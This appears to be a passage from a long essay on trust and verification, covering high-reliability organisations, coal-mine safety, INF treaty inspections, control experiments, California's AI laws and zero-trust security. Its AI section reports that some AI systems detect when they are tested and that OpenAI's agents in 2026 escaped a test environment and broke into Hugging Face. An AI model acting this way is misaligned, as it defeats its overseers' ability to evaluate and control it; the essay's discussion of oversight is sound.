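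Burns, Mearns and McGeorge (2006), in *Explicit and implicit trust within safety culture*, measured attitudes at a UK gas plant by asking workers directly about their trust in others and by giving them a priming task. In a typical priming task, a person briefly sees a word such as "supervisor" and then sorts favourable and unfavourable words as fast as possible. If the first word speeds up the response to favourable words, researchers infer an automatic positive attitude. The workers expressed trust in their workmates, supervisors and senior managers when asked directly, but showed trust only in their workmates on the priming task.

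This is a reason for caution about interviews at places like Diablo Canyon. Workers may say they trust a manager because they do, because they think they should, or because the manager might hear what they said. The priming task avoids some of this problem, but reacting quickly to a word is very different from trusting someone with your life.

Burns and colleagues also found, without looking for it, that workers who showed more implicit trust tended to show more implicit distrust. If trust and distrust were opposites, the relationship should have been negative. Of all the survey results, this one comes closest to the idea that people in hazardous jobs hold both attitudes at once. But it may partly reflect how the task works, because somebody who reacts strongly to every prime could score high on both measures. The researchers also studied only one plant, so they could not tell whether plants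 with this mixture were safer than others.

Two other articles in the issue relied on interviews and case studies. In *Risk, trust and safety culture in UK train operating companies*, Jeffcott, Pidgeon and colleagues (2006) spent two years interviewing more than 500 employees of four train companies, individually and in focus groups. They concluded that the privatisation of the railways in 1993 and the reorganisation that followed had important effects on trust and safety culture. Cooper also credits them with warning that people who have complete confidence in the safety of their workplace may take less responsibility for it and so become more vulnerable to accidents.

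In *Trust Relations in High‐Reliability Organizations*, Cox, Jones and Collinson (2006) examined cases of high and low trust in the nuclear and offshore industries. They wrote that managers who share information signal to employees that they can be trusted. Cooper cites their article for a link between mistrust and low reporting of incidents. Case studies like these can suggest how trust affects safety, but they can't measure the size of the effect.

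In this research, workers' distrust of managers is mostly associated with less safe work. Cooper's review cites a 2011 study of safety leaders by Conchie, Taylor and Charlton to support the claim that deep mistrust of management harms workers' safety behaviour. Other studies in the review link trust in co-workers to fewer incidents and trust in management to fewer accidents.

The clearest case of useful distrust between people concerns new recruits. Cooper cites research by Burt, Chmiel and Hayes (2009) on dangerous industries such as forestry, where established workers distrust newcomers until they have proved that they work safely. Cooper considers this distrust itself a form of risk control. It might work because people watch a newcomer more closely. But the distrust is temporary and concerns one skill. A supporter of the one-scale theory would call it low trust in someone who has yet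 to earn more.

Most surveys of this kind show only that attitudes and safety are correlated, and safety may influence attitudes rather than the reverse. Cooper cites work by Barling, Kelloway and Iverson (2003) indicating that workplace injuries lead to distrust of management. A platform with many accidents might therefore have distrustful workers even if their distrust did nothing to cause the accidents.

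The researchers also mean different things by safety. Surveys often deal with individual injuries and everyday safety behaviour, while HRO researchers focus mainly on avoiding catastrophes. Schulman writes that slips, trips and falls may get no more attention in HROs than elsewhere. An attitude that prevents individual injuries may do little to prevent a catastrophe, and vice versa.

### Mistrust in ten coal mines

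Some of the most detailed evidence that distrust does harm comes from Gunningham and Sinclair's *A Cluster of Mistrust* (2011), a study of ten Australian coal mines belonging to three companies. The researchers ranked each company's mines on five years of injury figures, incident reports, compensation claims and internal audits, giving more weight to recent years. They also asked corporate managers to rank the mines, and the two sets of rankings largely agreed. They selected mines only from the top and bottom and carried out 120 interviews, about half with managers and half with workers.

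Mistrust was much more common at the less safe mines. Gunningham and Sinclair identified six conditions that went with it:

- an event that had wrecked relations, such as managers crossing a picket line to cut coal themselves
- a divided workforce
- mixed messages about safety and production
- a high turnover of senior managers
- managers who kept to themselves
- resentment of interference from head office

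The three least safe mines had all six conditions, and two others in the low-safety group had four and five. None of the five safest mines had more than three.

The interviews suggest that mistrust can undermine a safety system that looks sound on paper. One mine required workers to fill in a risk-assessment card at the start of each shift and each new job. Workers said managers gave them no time for this and were angry if they took it. Many filled in a week's worth of cards at home, before they knew what the jobs would be. At another mine, workers did not report falling asleep at work, sometimes while operating large machines. Management had promised not to blame anyone who reported this, but the workers believed they would lose their jobs.

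At the safer mines, managers used shift changes to talk to the crews. They also replied directly to anyone who reported a hazard, even if they had decided to do nothing about it. Workers accepted such decisions as long as somebody explained them promptly.

This evidence still shows only an association. Gunningham and Sinclair drew their six conditions from interviews at the same ten mines where they then counted them, so it is unsurprising that the conditions separate the two groups well. They also left out the middling mines, which made the contrast look sharper than it would across the whole industry. A run of injuries could have damaged relations as easily as poor relations could have led to injuries. Managers at the least safe mines blamed difficult rock, gas and old equipment. Corporate managers rejected this explanation, and one noted that the company's two safest mines had very different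 physical conditions, but the researchers could not check either side's claims.

The explanation of how mistrust does harm is more convincing than the count, because it matches what happens elsewhere. *High-Reliability Health Care* (2013) describes a cycle in which hospital staff report errors because they trust their colleagues and managers, managers fix the problems and tell them so, and the staff become more willing to report. The Field Guide mentions a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson in which better-led nursing units reported more errors than others because their staff were more open about them. Chronic unease depends on such reports, because a manager who worries constantly about hidden faults will learn little about them if the people who know are afraid of her.

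If workers stop expecting managers to listen, they may report their concerns elsewhere. *Striving for safety* describes how pressure to cut costs at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut led to maintenance backlogs and unhappy staff, with employees sending about 50 allegations a year to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The workers were evidently watchful, but managers had not used what the workers knew to fix the problems.

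### Sagan's challenge and the choice of cases

HRO researchers emphasise leaders who put safety first, backup channels, local authority to act, a strong culture and constant training, according to Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019). In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared this view with Perrow's, using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had exploded by accident, so those guarding them looked highly reliable, but Sagan found many close calls.

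One of these involved a B-52 bomber that was circling the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland in 1968 as a backup. Its crew was there to report whether a sudden loss of contact with the station meant a Soviet attack. The bomber caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had exploded, it might have looked like the attack the crew was supposed to confirm or rule out. Sagan argued that extra safeguards can make a system more complicated and give it new ways to fail. He also argued that military organisations had reasons to play down such events, which made it harder to learn from them.

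This objection applies to any organisation that responds to each new doubt by adding a check. Diablo Canyon had more than 4,500 written procedures in the early 1990s, and the number was growing by about 10 per cent a year. La Porte and Thomas asked whether so many rules might make the plant brittle, but thought perhaps not, because the staff assumed that every procedure might contain a flaw and became nervous when everything seemed right. That is a reasonable reply, but it depends on a suspicion that later staff might not share.

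Diablo Canyon's later record is mixed. In 2000 its owner met the regulator in public to discuss the results of a safety-culture survey and the corrective actions it planned (NRC, *Summary of Public Meeting Held on May 19, 2000*, 2000). Lochbaum's *Fission Stories #38* (2011) reports that the emergency cooling system for one reactor failed a test in October 2009 because vital valves did not open. Legal Planet's *Multiple failures exposed Diablo Canyon to higher risk* (2011) describes a mistake with safety equipment there that went unnoticed for 18 months. Either nobody had inspected the equipment, or inspectors had repeatedly missed the problem, or somebody had failed to report it or act on it. This happened some twenty years after the fieldwork, so it does not show that the original description was wrong, but a plant with a reputation for endless checking still missed a serious fault for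 a long time.

The complaint that researchers picked cases that already looked reliable is also sound. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, confirms that the Berkeley group did so deliberately and never intended to test a large sample to see which organisations qualified. This makes it difficult to say which of the organisations' habits matter. The researchers had no failing organisations for comparison, and if crews in failing organisations also watched each other closely, that habit could not explain the difference in reliability.

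Some habits of a reliable organisation may serve no purpose. In the first chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*, Roberts retells a story about an officer who watched a gun drill and asked what one part of it was for. Nobody knew until an old soldier explained that it was for holding the horses, which were long gone. Roberts thinks HROs probably have similar relics. An outsider listing the gun crew's practices would include this one and might recommend it to others.

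Roberts also points out that the group studied parts of organisations, which may not represent the whole. The carrier Enterprise, whose arresting-gear record looked so good, ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego around the time of the fieldwork. Rochlin and colleagues suggested that a difficult exercise, combining elements of two usually held separately, may have contributed.

Perrow accused the researchers of "going native", meaning that they had become too close to their subjects to judge them fairly. This worry has some basis. Rochlin and colleagues published their carrier study in a naval journal and addressed part of it to their "gracious host, the Navy community". Bourrier adds that the group never described its methods very fully. But the researchers were open about some of the risks. They warned that carrier crews were slow to admit that they were not ready, and reported that officers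 on one ship had been unhappy with their own performance.

The lack of an agreed definition troubled Rochlin too. He regretted the name "high-reliability organisation" because it suggested a fixed standard of performance that the group had never set, and he thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Bourrier writes that many readers skipped the group's original criteria and took the list of habits as a recipe for excellence. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both HRO research and Perrow's theory, partly for confusing reliability with safety. On a carrier, for instance, sailors could set all four arresting engines exactly as ordered and still lose an aircraft because the order was wrong.

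La Porte replied to Sagan in 1994 that HRO research did not compete with Perrow's theory and could be seen as a continuation of it. The group's work on Diablo Canyon partly supports this, since La Porte and Thomas thanked Perrow for his comments on their draft. They also said that they did not consider the plant representative and would not generalise from it. They used it to disprove the common assumption that regulated companies always do as little as they can, for which one well-documented exception is enough. Rochlin likewise wrote that making things work better "was not the reason for our being there".

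These replies are fair, but they support a more modest claim than the one managers and consultants usually take from the research. A single case can show that people are able to rely heavily on one another while checking constantly. To show that this keeps them safe, researchers would need to find that similar organisations without this combination are less safe.

### How strong is the case for the combination?

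The fieldwork is good evidence that heavy reliance and constant checking can coexist. Observers on the carriers and at Diablo Canyon saw both, often in the same routine. Perhaps more surprisingly, crews and staff seem to have tolerated being watched and even valued it.

There is much less evidence of high distrust between colleagues. The Diablo Canyon groups had mild doubts about each other's competence, and forestry crews are wary of beginners. The gas workers' implicit distrust rose with their implicit trust, though the reasons are uncertain. Consistent with the five habits, people in reliable organisations are most suspicious of procedures, equipment and past success. Workers who strongly distrust their superiors' motives, as at the worst coal mines, tend to hide problems.

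This research also hasn't shown that combining reliance with checking is what makes an organisation reliable. Training is an obvious rival explanation. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose preparation for deployment was cut by two weeks to save money. This visibly increased the risks to the crew and equipment, though the sailors' attitudes to one another had presumably changed little. Money and regulation matter too. Diablo Canyon could afford reviewers at about $100,000 each per year because one of its reactors earned more than that in a little over an hour.

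A better test would compare similar crews with different records, such as refuelling teams at a dozen nuclear plants. Researchers could ask each member separately about colleagues' honesty, colleagues' skill and the soundness of the procedures, and count the errors each crew made, caught and missed over several years. Existing evidence suggests the best crews would have great confidence in each other's honesty and little in their procedures. If they also strongly distrusted their colleagues, the bolder claim would have the support it now lacks.

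## Does verifying contradict or damage trust?

The carrier crews tolerated constant checking and even seem to have valued it. In many other workplaces, a request to check someone's work sounds like an accusation. "Trust but verify" implies that people can do both. Some critics say that a person who insists on checking does not really trust. Others accept that trust and checking can coexist for a while, but think that checking gradually reduces trust. Experiments have tested only the second objection, with mixed results.

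### A Soviet slogan in the White House

"Trust but verify" is a rhyming saying in Russian, *doveryai, no proveryai*. English writers often attribute it to Lenin, who urged Marxist workers to take nobody's word and check everything, but the saying does not appear in his works. It is also missing from Vladimir Dal's vast nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs, so it is probably not very old.

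The phrase seems to have caught on in 1938, late in Stalin's Great Purge. Local party branches had been persecuting members indiscriminately, and the leadership now blamed this on careerists and hidden enemies. That February, an editorial in *Pravda* told officials to trust people and verify their work at the same time, arguing that only an enemy would want to spread blind distrust. The slogan was therefore a call for more trust.

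Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian culture, taught Ronald Reagan the phrase "trust but verify" in the 1980s after advising him that Russians like to talk in proverbs, and he used it often. On 8 December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The official transcript, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Reagan, 1987), records him repeating the maxim and Gorbachev replying, "You repeat that at every meeting." *Historic Missile Treaty Signed*, in the Los Angeles Times, took the phrase as a reference to the treaty's strict provisions against cheating.

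### What the treaty's inspectors could do

Reagan said the treaty would remove more than 1,500 deployed Soviet warheads and about 400 American ones. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, over two-thirds of them Soviet, according to CHNM, a history centre at George Mason University.

Each side could check this for itself. Each gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and inspectors visited the listed sites to count the missiles. They watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. A team had to give at least 16 hours' notice before landing in the country, but it named the site only after it arrived. The hosts then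 had nine hours to get the team there.

Up to 30 American inspectors could live outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors could live outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage, so the Americans measured vehicles leaving the plant that were large enough to hold an SS-20. They could also look inside a missile canister up to eight times a year.

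These measures still left gaps. The short-notice visits covered only declared sites, and everywhere else had to be monitored by satellite. American negotiators had once wanted the right to inspect anywhere at any time, but gave up the idea when they considered that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American plants.

Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan on arms control, defended the treaty by arguing that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviets any benefit from it. This standard is much easier to meet than catching every violation. Suppose there are 100 declared sites and inspectors visit 20 of them at random in a year. If the other side hides missiles at one site, inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of visiting it. If it hides missiles at ten sites, they have about a 90 per cent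 chance of visiting at least one. Small-scale cheating may well escape notice, but it would make little military difference.

The inspections ended in 2001, while the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. This shows that the treaty's early success depended on more than the signatures. It does not prove that continued inspections would have saved the treaty, because inspectors at the old sites might not have found the new missile.

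### Is a person who checks really trusting?

For Mayer and colleagues, trust means being willing to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party. Reagan would sign the treaty only if his inspectors could live outside the Soviet missile factory, so he does not seem to have been willing to be vulnerable without them. On this view he relied on the Soviets without trusting them, and included the word "trust" in his maxim out of politeness. Later American officials dropped the polite wording. In 2013 Secretary of State John Kerry announced a standard of "verify and verify" for the disposal of Syria's chemical weapons, and in 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo recommended that the United States "distrust and verify" in its dealings with China.

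The definition concerns what a person would be willing to do if she could not check, so it allows her to check when she can. A surgeon may be prepared to close a wound on a nurse's word that no sponge is missing, and still ask for a count because it takes only a minute. Whether she trusts the nurse depends on what she would do in an emergency with no time to count. If she would still close the wound, she both trusts and verifies. Reagan probably would not have gone ahead without verification, so the same maxim describes two quite different relationships.

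Defenders of "trust but verify" also reply that nobody can check everything, so anyone who verifies must still trust the other party between checks and on whatever the checks do not cover.

Checking only some of a person's work does not always mean trusting them with the rest. Suppose a company audits one expense claim in twenty, at random, and an employee can gain £100 by padding a claim. On average, he would get away with it nineteen times for every time the auditors caught him, so if only fear keeps him honest, getting caught must cost him more than £1,900. Dismissal would cost him far more than that, so a company that dismisses cheats can pay the other nineteen claims without trusting him. If the penalty is a mild telling-off and the company still pays without worrying, it is trusting him to be honest.

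The gaps in the INF inspections can be read in the same way. American officials were trusting the Soviets if they accepted the gaps because they thought the Soviets meant to keep their word. If they accepted them because minor cheating would not have been worth the Soviets' trouble, as Nitze's standard implies, they were judging Soviet interests instead. Verification leaves room for trust and sometimes needs it, but a person can verify without trusting anybody.

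### When watching or controlling people backfires

In 1958 the psychologist Lloyd Strickland published the best-known experiment on how monitoring affects the person doing it. Each participant supervised two workers, who were in fact fictitious. Over ten rounds, the participant could inspect one worker's output nine times and the other's only twice. Both workers turned out to have produced the same satisfactory amount. When participants could then choose whom to inspect in later rounds, they mostly kept inspecting the worker they had inspected more often, and they considered him less trustworthy.

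The closely watched worker had done nothing to deserve the supervisor's doubt. But she had watched him nine times out of ten, so she couldn't tell whether he worked well because he was reliable or because she was watching. The other worker had eight chances to slack off unseen and evidently did not take them. Close supervision had left her in doubt about the first worker, and that doubt then seemed to justify more supervision. Arie Kruglanski found a similar pattern in 1970.

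Checking may also affect the person being checked. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had students play a game in pairs. One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who received two points for each point given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice free or require a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game. Agents stated in advance how much they would give in each case.

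Imposing either of the two lower minimums reduced how much agents gave. If agents were purely selfish, any minimum would have increased it, because they would give nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum when forced.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
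| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Many agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave less than they would have without one. A minimum of 20 points was high enough to make up for the loss. Weak control was therefore worse than either strong control or none.

In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner published four repetitions of the two lower-minimum versions, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control has a hidden cost, but it was usually too small to cancel out the benefit. So the original finding that a minimum leaves the principal worse off is much less secure than the finding that some people resent it.

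The game also contains no verification, since the principal restricts what the agent may do but nobody checks afterwards whether the agent did as promised. A 2008 experiment by David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval came closer, with participants doing a real task under varying amounts of monitoring. Monitoring reduced effort only above a certain level, and the effect depended on whether principal and agent had any personal link, apparently because being checked is less insulting among strangers.

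People can also behave worse when nobody checks their work. In a field study, Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) worked with a company whose call-centre staff earned more for each donation they recorded, which tempted them to record pledges that nobody had made. The company called some donors back to check, and the researchers varied how much of this checking the staff could see. When checking seemed to fall, a significant share of the staff cheated more, so abandoning it to show trust would have cost the company money. Many others didn't change their behaviour, and the difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them.

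### Checks that apply to everyone

In Falk and Kosfeld's game, agents can resent the principal who imposes a minimum. They gave more when the experimenters built the same minimum into the rules than when a principal imposed it. In a 2011 follow-up, Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic predicted that people would accept control as legitimate if it was not aimed at one particular agent, or if it protected something that belonged to the agent. The hidden costs of control were lower in both cases.

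These results support Luhmann's argument that when an organisation builds distrust into roles and procedures, people need not take a check as a judgement of their character. Cashiers rarely take offence when a manager counts their till at closing time, because the manager counts every till. The same check would cause offence if the manager counted only one cashier's till.

In 1926 the Soviet trade union leader Mikhail Tomsky told a congress not to be shy about checking comrades who handled money. He said that democracy rested on organised mass distrust, and that he trusted a man when he elected him and checked on him afterwards. The criminologist John Braithwaite recommended in *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust* (1998) that societies build distrust into their institutions, with powers that check one another, while encouraging people to trust each other in everyday dealings.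 Strong institutions make everyday trust safer because they limit the damage when it is misplaced. Braithwaite argued that guardians should stand in a circle and watch each other, because a hierarchy always has somebody at the top whom nobody watches.

Braithwaite had also found, with Toni Makkai, that Australian nursing homes improved their compliance more when their managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. The homes were still inspected, but the inspectors' manner evidently mattered too, and a rule cannot fully guarantee how inspectors treat managers.

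An impersonal check avoids offence because it singles nobody out, but it becomes a formality if the people doing it see no use in it. At one of the coal mines Gunningham and Sinclair studied, many workers filled in their risk-assessment cards at home, a week's worth at a time.

### Machines take no offence, but their makers might

The hidden cost of control in Falk and Kosfeld's game comes from people who feel distrusted, and there is no reason to expect the same reaction from an ordinary machine such as a thermometer. A language model could imitate a resentful employee because it has learned from text about them, but these experiments give no evidence either way. Fear of dismissal also does not carry over directly to machines, so random audits do little to deter them. Audits help only if someone uses the results to repair, restrict or retrain the machine.

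Strickland's problem for supervisors can also arise with machines. A machine's results under observation are good evidence of how it works unobserved if it works the same way in both cases, but not if it can detect a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on, while on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Regulators had verified the cars but learned little about how they behaved unobserved. Some AI systems can also detect when they are being tested, which makes this a practical problem for anyone who evaluates them.

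The motives behind the Volkswagen software were those of its engineers and managers. People who make and operate machines can resent a check, do the minimum to pass it, or hide problems from an inspector they consider hostile. They can also fear penalties and care about their reputation. Operators also tend to stop checking a machine that usually works. Most of the experimental findings on trust and control therefore apply to AI companies and their staff, and far fewer apply to their products.

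### California's "trust but verify" law

California has applied the maxim to these companies. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill and asked three academics to lead a report on what the state should do instead. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* the following June, and set out principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'" for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. They wanted developers to disclose more about how they acquire data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release, and about the models' effects afterwards. They also recommended protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm, so that the public would not have to depend on developers' disclosures alone. The report did not endorse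 any particular bill.

A month later, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments to Senate Bill 53 that built on this approach. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

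| What a large developer must provide | Who receives it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, reviewed every year, describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks | The public | Whether the company's visible conduct matches it |
| A report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved | The public | The released model itself, but not the full assessments |
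| Summaries of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, because the summaries are exempt from public-records requests |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services for the 15-day reports, and a suitable authority such as the police for the urgent ones | Only what becomes known independently, though members of the public may report incidents too |

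A developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed this group. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. This maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the heavier category.

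SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It gives nobody the right to enter a laboratory, examine an unreleased model or repeat a company's tests. A developer must describe its approach to outside evaluation, but it could meet this requirement by reporting that no outsider took part. The law does not include the proposed safe harbour for independent researchers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having "no systematic way to verify compliance" and for leaving enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That criticism is fair, because a company's summary of its own test results is still the company's word, even if lying in it is illegal. Under the INF Treaty, the parties also reported their own data, but inspectors then checked it by counting the missiles.

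Supporters see the law as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes it as a way to gather evidence for later policy while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Under the law, government trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but has the power to test their claims. But the report also calls on California to strengthen outside evaluation and obtain enough information about serious incidents. The group of people involved in oversight is small at present. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped to write the Carnegie one, has since joined the AI company Anthropic, and another of the Carnegie writers now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

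The law met its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. State officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the four kinds of critical incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a threat to more than 50 people or a billion dollars of property. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under a similar threshold, the sailor on the aircraft carrier would not have had to report the missing tool.

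OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The governor's office called the laws the first in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) places California third, alongside Connecticut and Virginia. The laws should slowly help to create a profession of AI auditors.

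For now, the strongest verification comes from older legal powers. In November, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. If so, the investigation revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had. Even so, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

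California's approach has spread anyway. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. The first public evidence of how well California's reporting works may come in 2027. From 1 January that year, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed.

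### "Never trust, always verify"

Computer security specialists have largely given up on Reagan's maxim. Company networks used to rely on a firewall to keep strangers out, and anyone inside could move around fairly freely. An intruder who stole one employee's password could reach almost everything. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought that people who claimed to trust but verify trusted a great deal and verified very little. In 2010 he proposed an alternative that he called "zero trust".

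The usual slogan for his approach is "never trust, always verify". The US standards agency NIST set out the details in 2020. Being inside the building or on the company network does not by itself give a user or device access. Each request goes to a control point, which checks the user's identity, the state of the device and whether the user needs that resource. Permission covers as little as possible and lasts only for the session. A payroll clerk who opens the salary database in the morning gets no access to the design files, and may have to prove her identity again in the afternoon.

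This sounds harsher than the Russian proverb, but it may cause less offence. Everyone has to log in, including the chief executive, so a request for a password implies nothing about anyone's honesty. The practice also suits machines, which make thousands of requests an hour and can't be offended by checks. It would be a poor model for friendship or most teamwork, where checking every act would take more effort than it saved.

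Verifying does not abolish trust either. The company must still depend on the software that grants permission, the people who write its rules, and the clerk once she has the salary records open. The control point checks that she is who she claims to be and is allowed to change a salary, but not that she types the right figure.

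## What is learned from reviewing acceptable results, and what from poor ones?

Unless the company redoes all the payroll clerk's work, it has to choose which salary figures to check. It could pick some that nobody has complained about, or investigate the ones that employees say are wrong. On a simple account, reviewing acceptable results gives managers grounds for confidence in the clerk, while reviewing poor results lets them find failures and their causes before they spread.

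The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman came close to this account for automated systems. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) recommended that engineers keep audit trails "to review failures & near misses", which makes systems more reliable. It gave the job of building trust to regulators, auditors, insurers and other outside bodies, which "develop trust in products and services by providing independent review". But these bodies review a system's whole design, operation and maintenance, including whatever went wrong. Shneiderman's 2021 slides calling for a "Flight Data Recorder for Every Robot" also listed preventive maintenance among the uses of such records, and that maintenance depends on data from robots that have not yet failed.

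*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) applies a similar idea to a single user. An AI system's explanations may help the user recognise correct outputs, which supports trust, and wrong ones, which supports distrust. The paper recommends "healthy distrust", where people keep using the system but look critically at its outputs.

People seem to gain confidence by checking results that turn out to be right. According to *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), employees using an AI tool for personnel questions came to trust it by checking its answers and comparing them with other sources. But because the tool was on an approved company platform, some employees trusted answers they had never checked. A manager who sees confidence growing therefore can't assume that anyone has reviewed the answers.

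### Soldiers who reviewed their successes

In the best-known comparison of the two kinds of review, *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) studied 98 soldiers in an elite Israeli unit. Each soldier memorised a route, then walked it alone for several hours without using a map, trying to reach about five points as fast as he could. After each exercise he spent about 14 minutes reviewing it with a commander.

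In one company, these conversations covered only what had gone wrong, as was the unit's custom. In the other, commanders also asked about the decisions behind what had gone well. Both companies spent about the same time on these conversations. Soldiers were scored almost entirely on points reached and speed, and their average scores changed as follows over the next three exercises.

| Exercise | Reviewed failures only | Reviewed failures and successes |
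|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

The company that reviewed both gained 30 points, and the other gained 17. Ellis and Davidi reported this difference in improvement as statistically significant (p = .05), but their test statistic gives a p-value of about .055, just above the usual threshold. The five-point gap in the last exercise could easily have arisen by chance, given how much individual scores varied.

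The study has other limitations. The company that reviewed both successes and failures had started behind, so some of its improvement may have been recovery from a poor start, although Ellis and Davidi point out that it later overtook the other company. The army assigned whole companies to each method, and they trained a week apart. Soldiers mentioned fog and moonlight among the reasons for their results, and both could have differed between the two weeks. The army also refused to let any group review only successes or go without reviews, so the study can't show what soldiers learn from reviewing successes alone.

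Interviews with ten soldiers from each company gave clearer results. Before the change, soldiers in both companies gave about seven causes for a failure but only about four for a success. After one company had spent a week reviewing both successes and failures, its average for successes rose to 7.3, while the other company's stayed at 4.0. When the other company later began reviewing successes too, its average rose to 7.1. The new reviews evidently made soldiers think more about why they had succeeded. However, someone who has spent a week answering that question will be able to list more causes, whether or not they are the right ones.

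*Systematic reflection* (Ellis, Carette and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2006 laboratory experiment in which people reviewed their correct actions, their mistakes, or both. After a failure, people improved most if they reviewed both, whereas after a success they improved most if they reviewed only their mistakes, perhaps because it is easier to admit mistakes when things have ended well.

### Do organisations learn more from failed launches?

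*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared learning from success and failure among organisations that launch rockets into orbit, and found that they learned more from failure. The organisations also retained the lessons of failure for longer, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

This may be partly because people study failures more closely. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Nobody investigates a safe landing that thoroughly. An organisation might learn just as much from its successes if it studied them as closely, but we cannot tell from the launch records.

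The launch study's statistical method is also a problem, because it can find learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the study among several that estimate how the chance of failure depends on the numbers of past successes and past failures. Suppose rockets fail at random. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises with every launch. Each failure therefore comes when the number of successes is at its highest for that number of past failures. As a result, past successes appear to cause failure, and past failures appear to prevent it.

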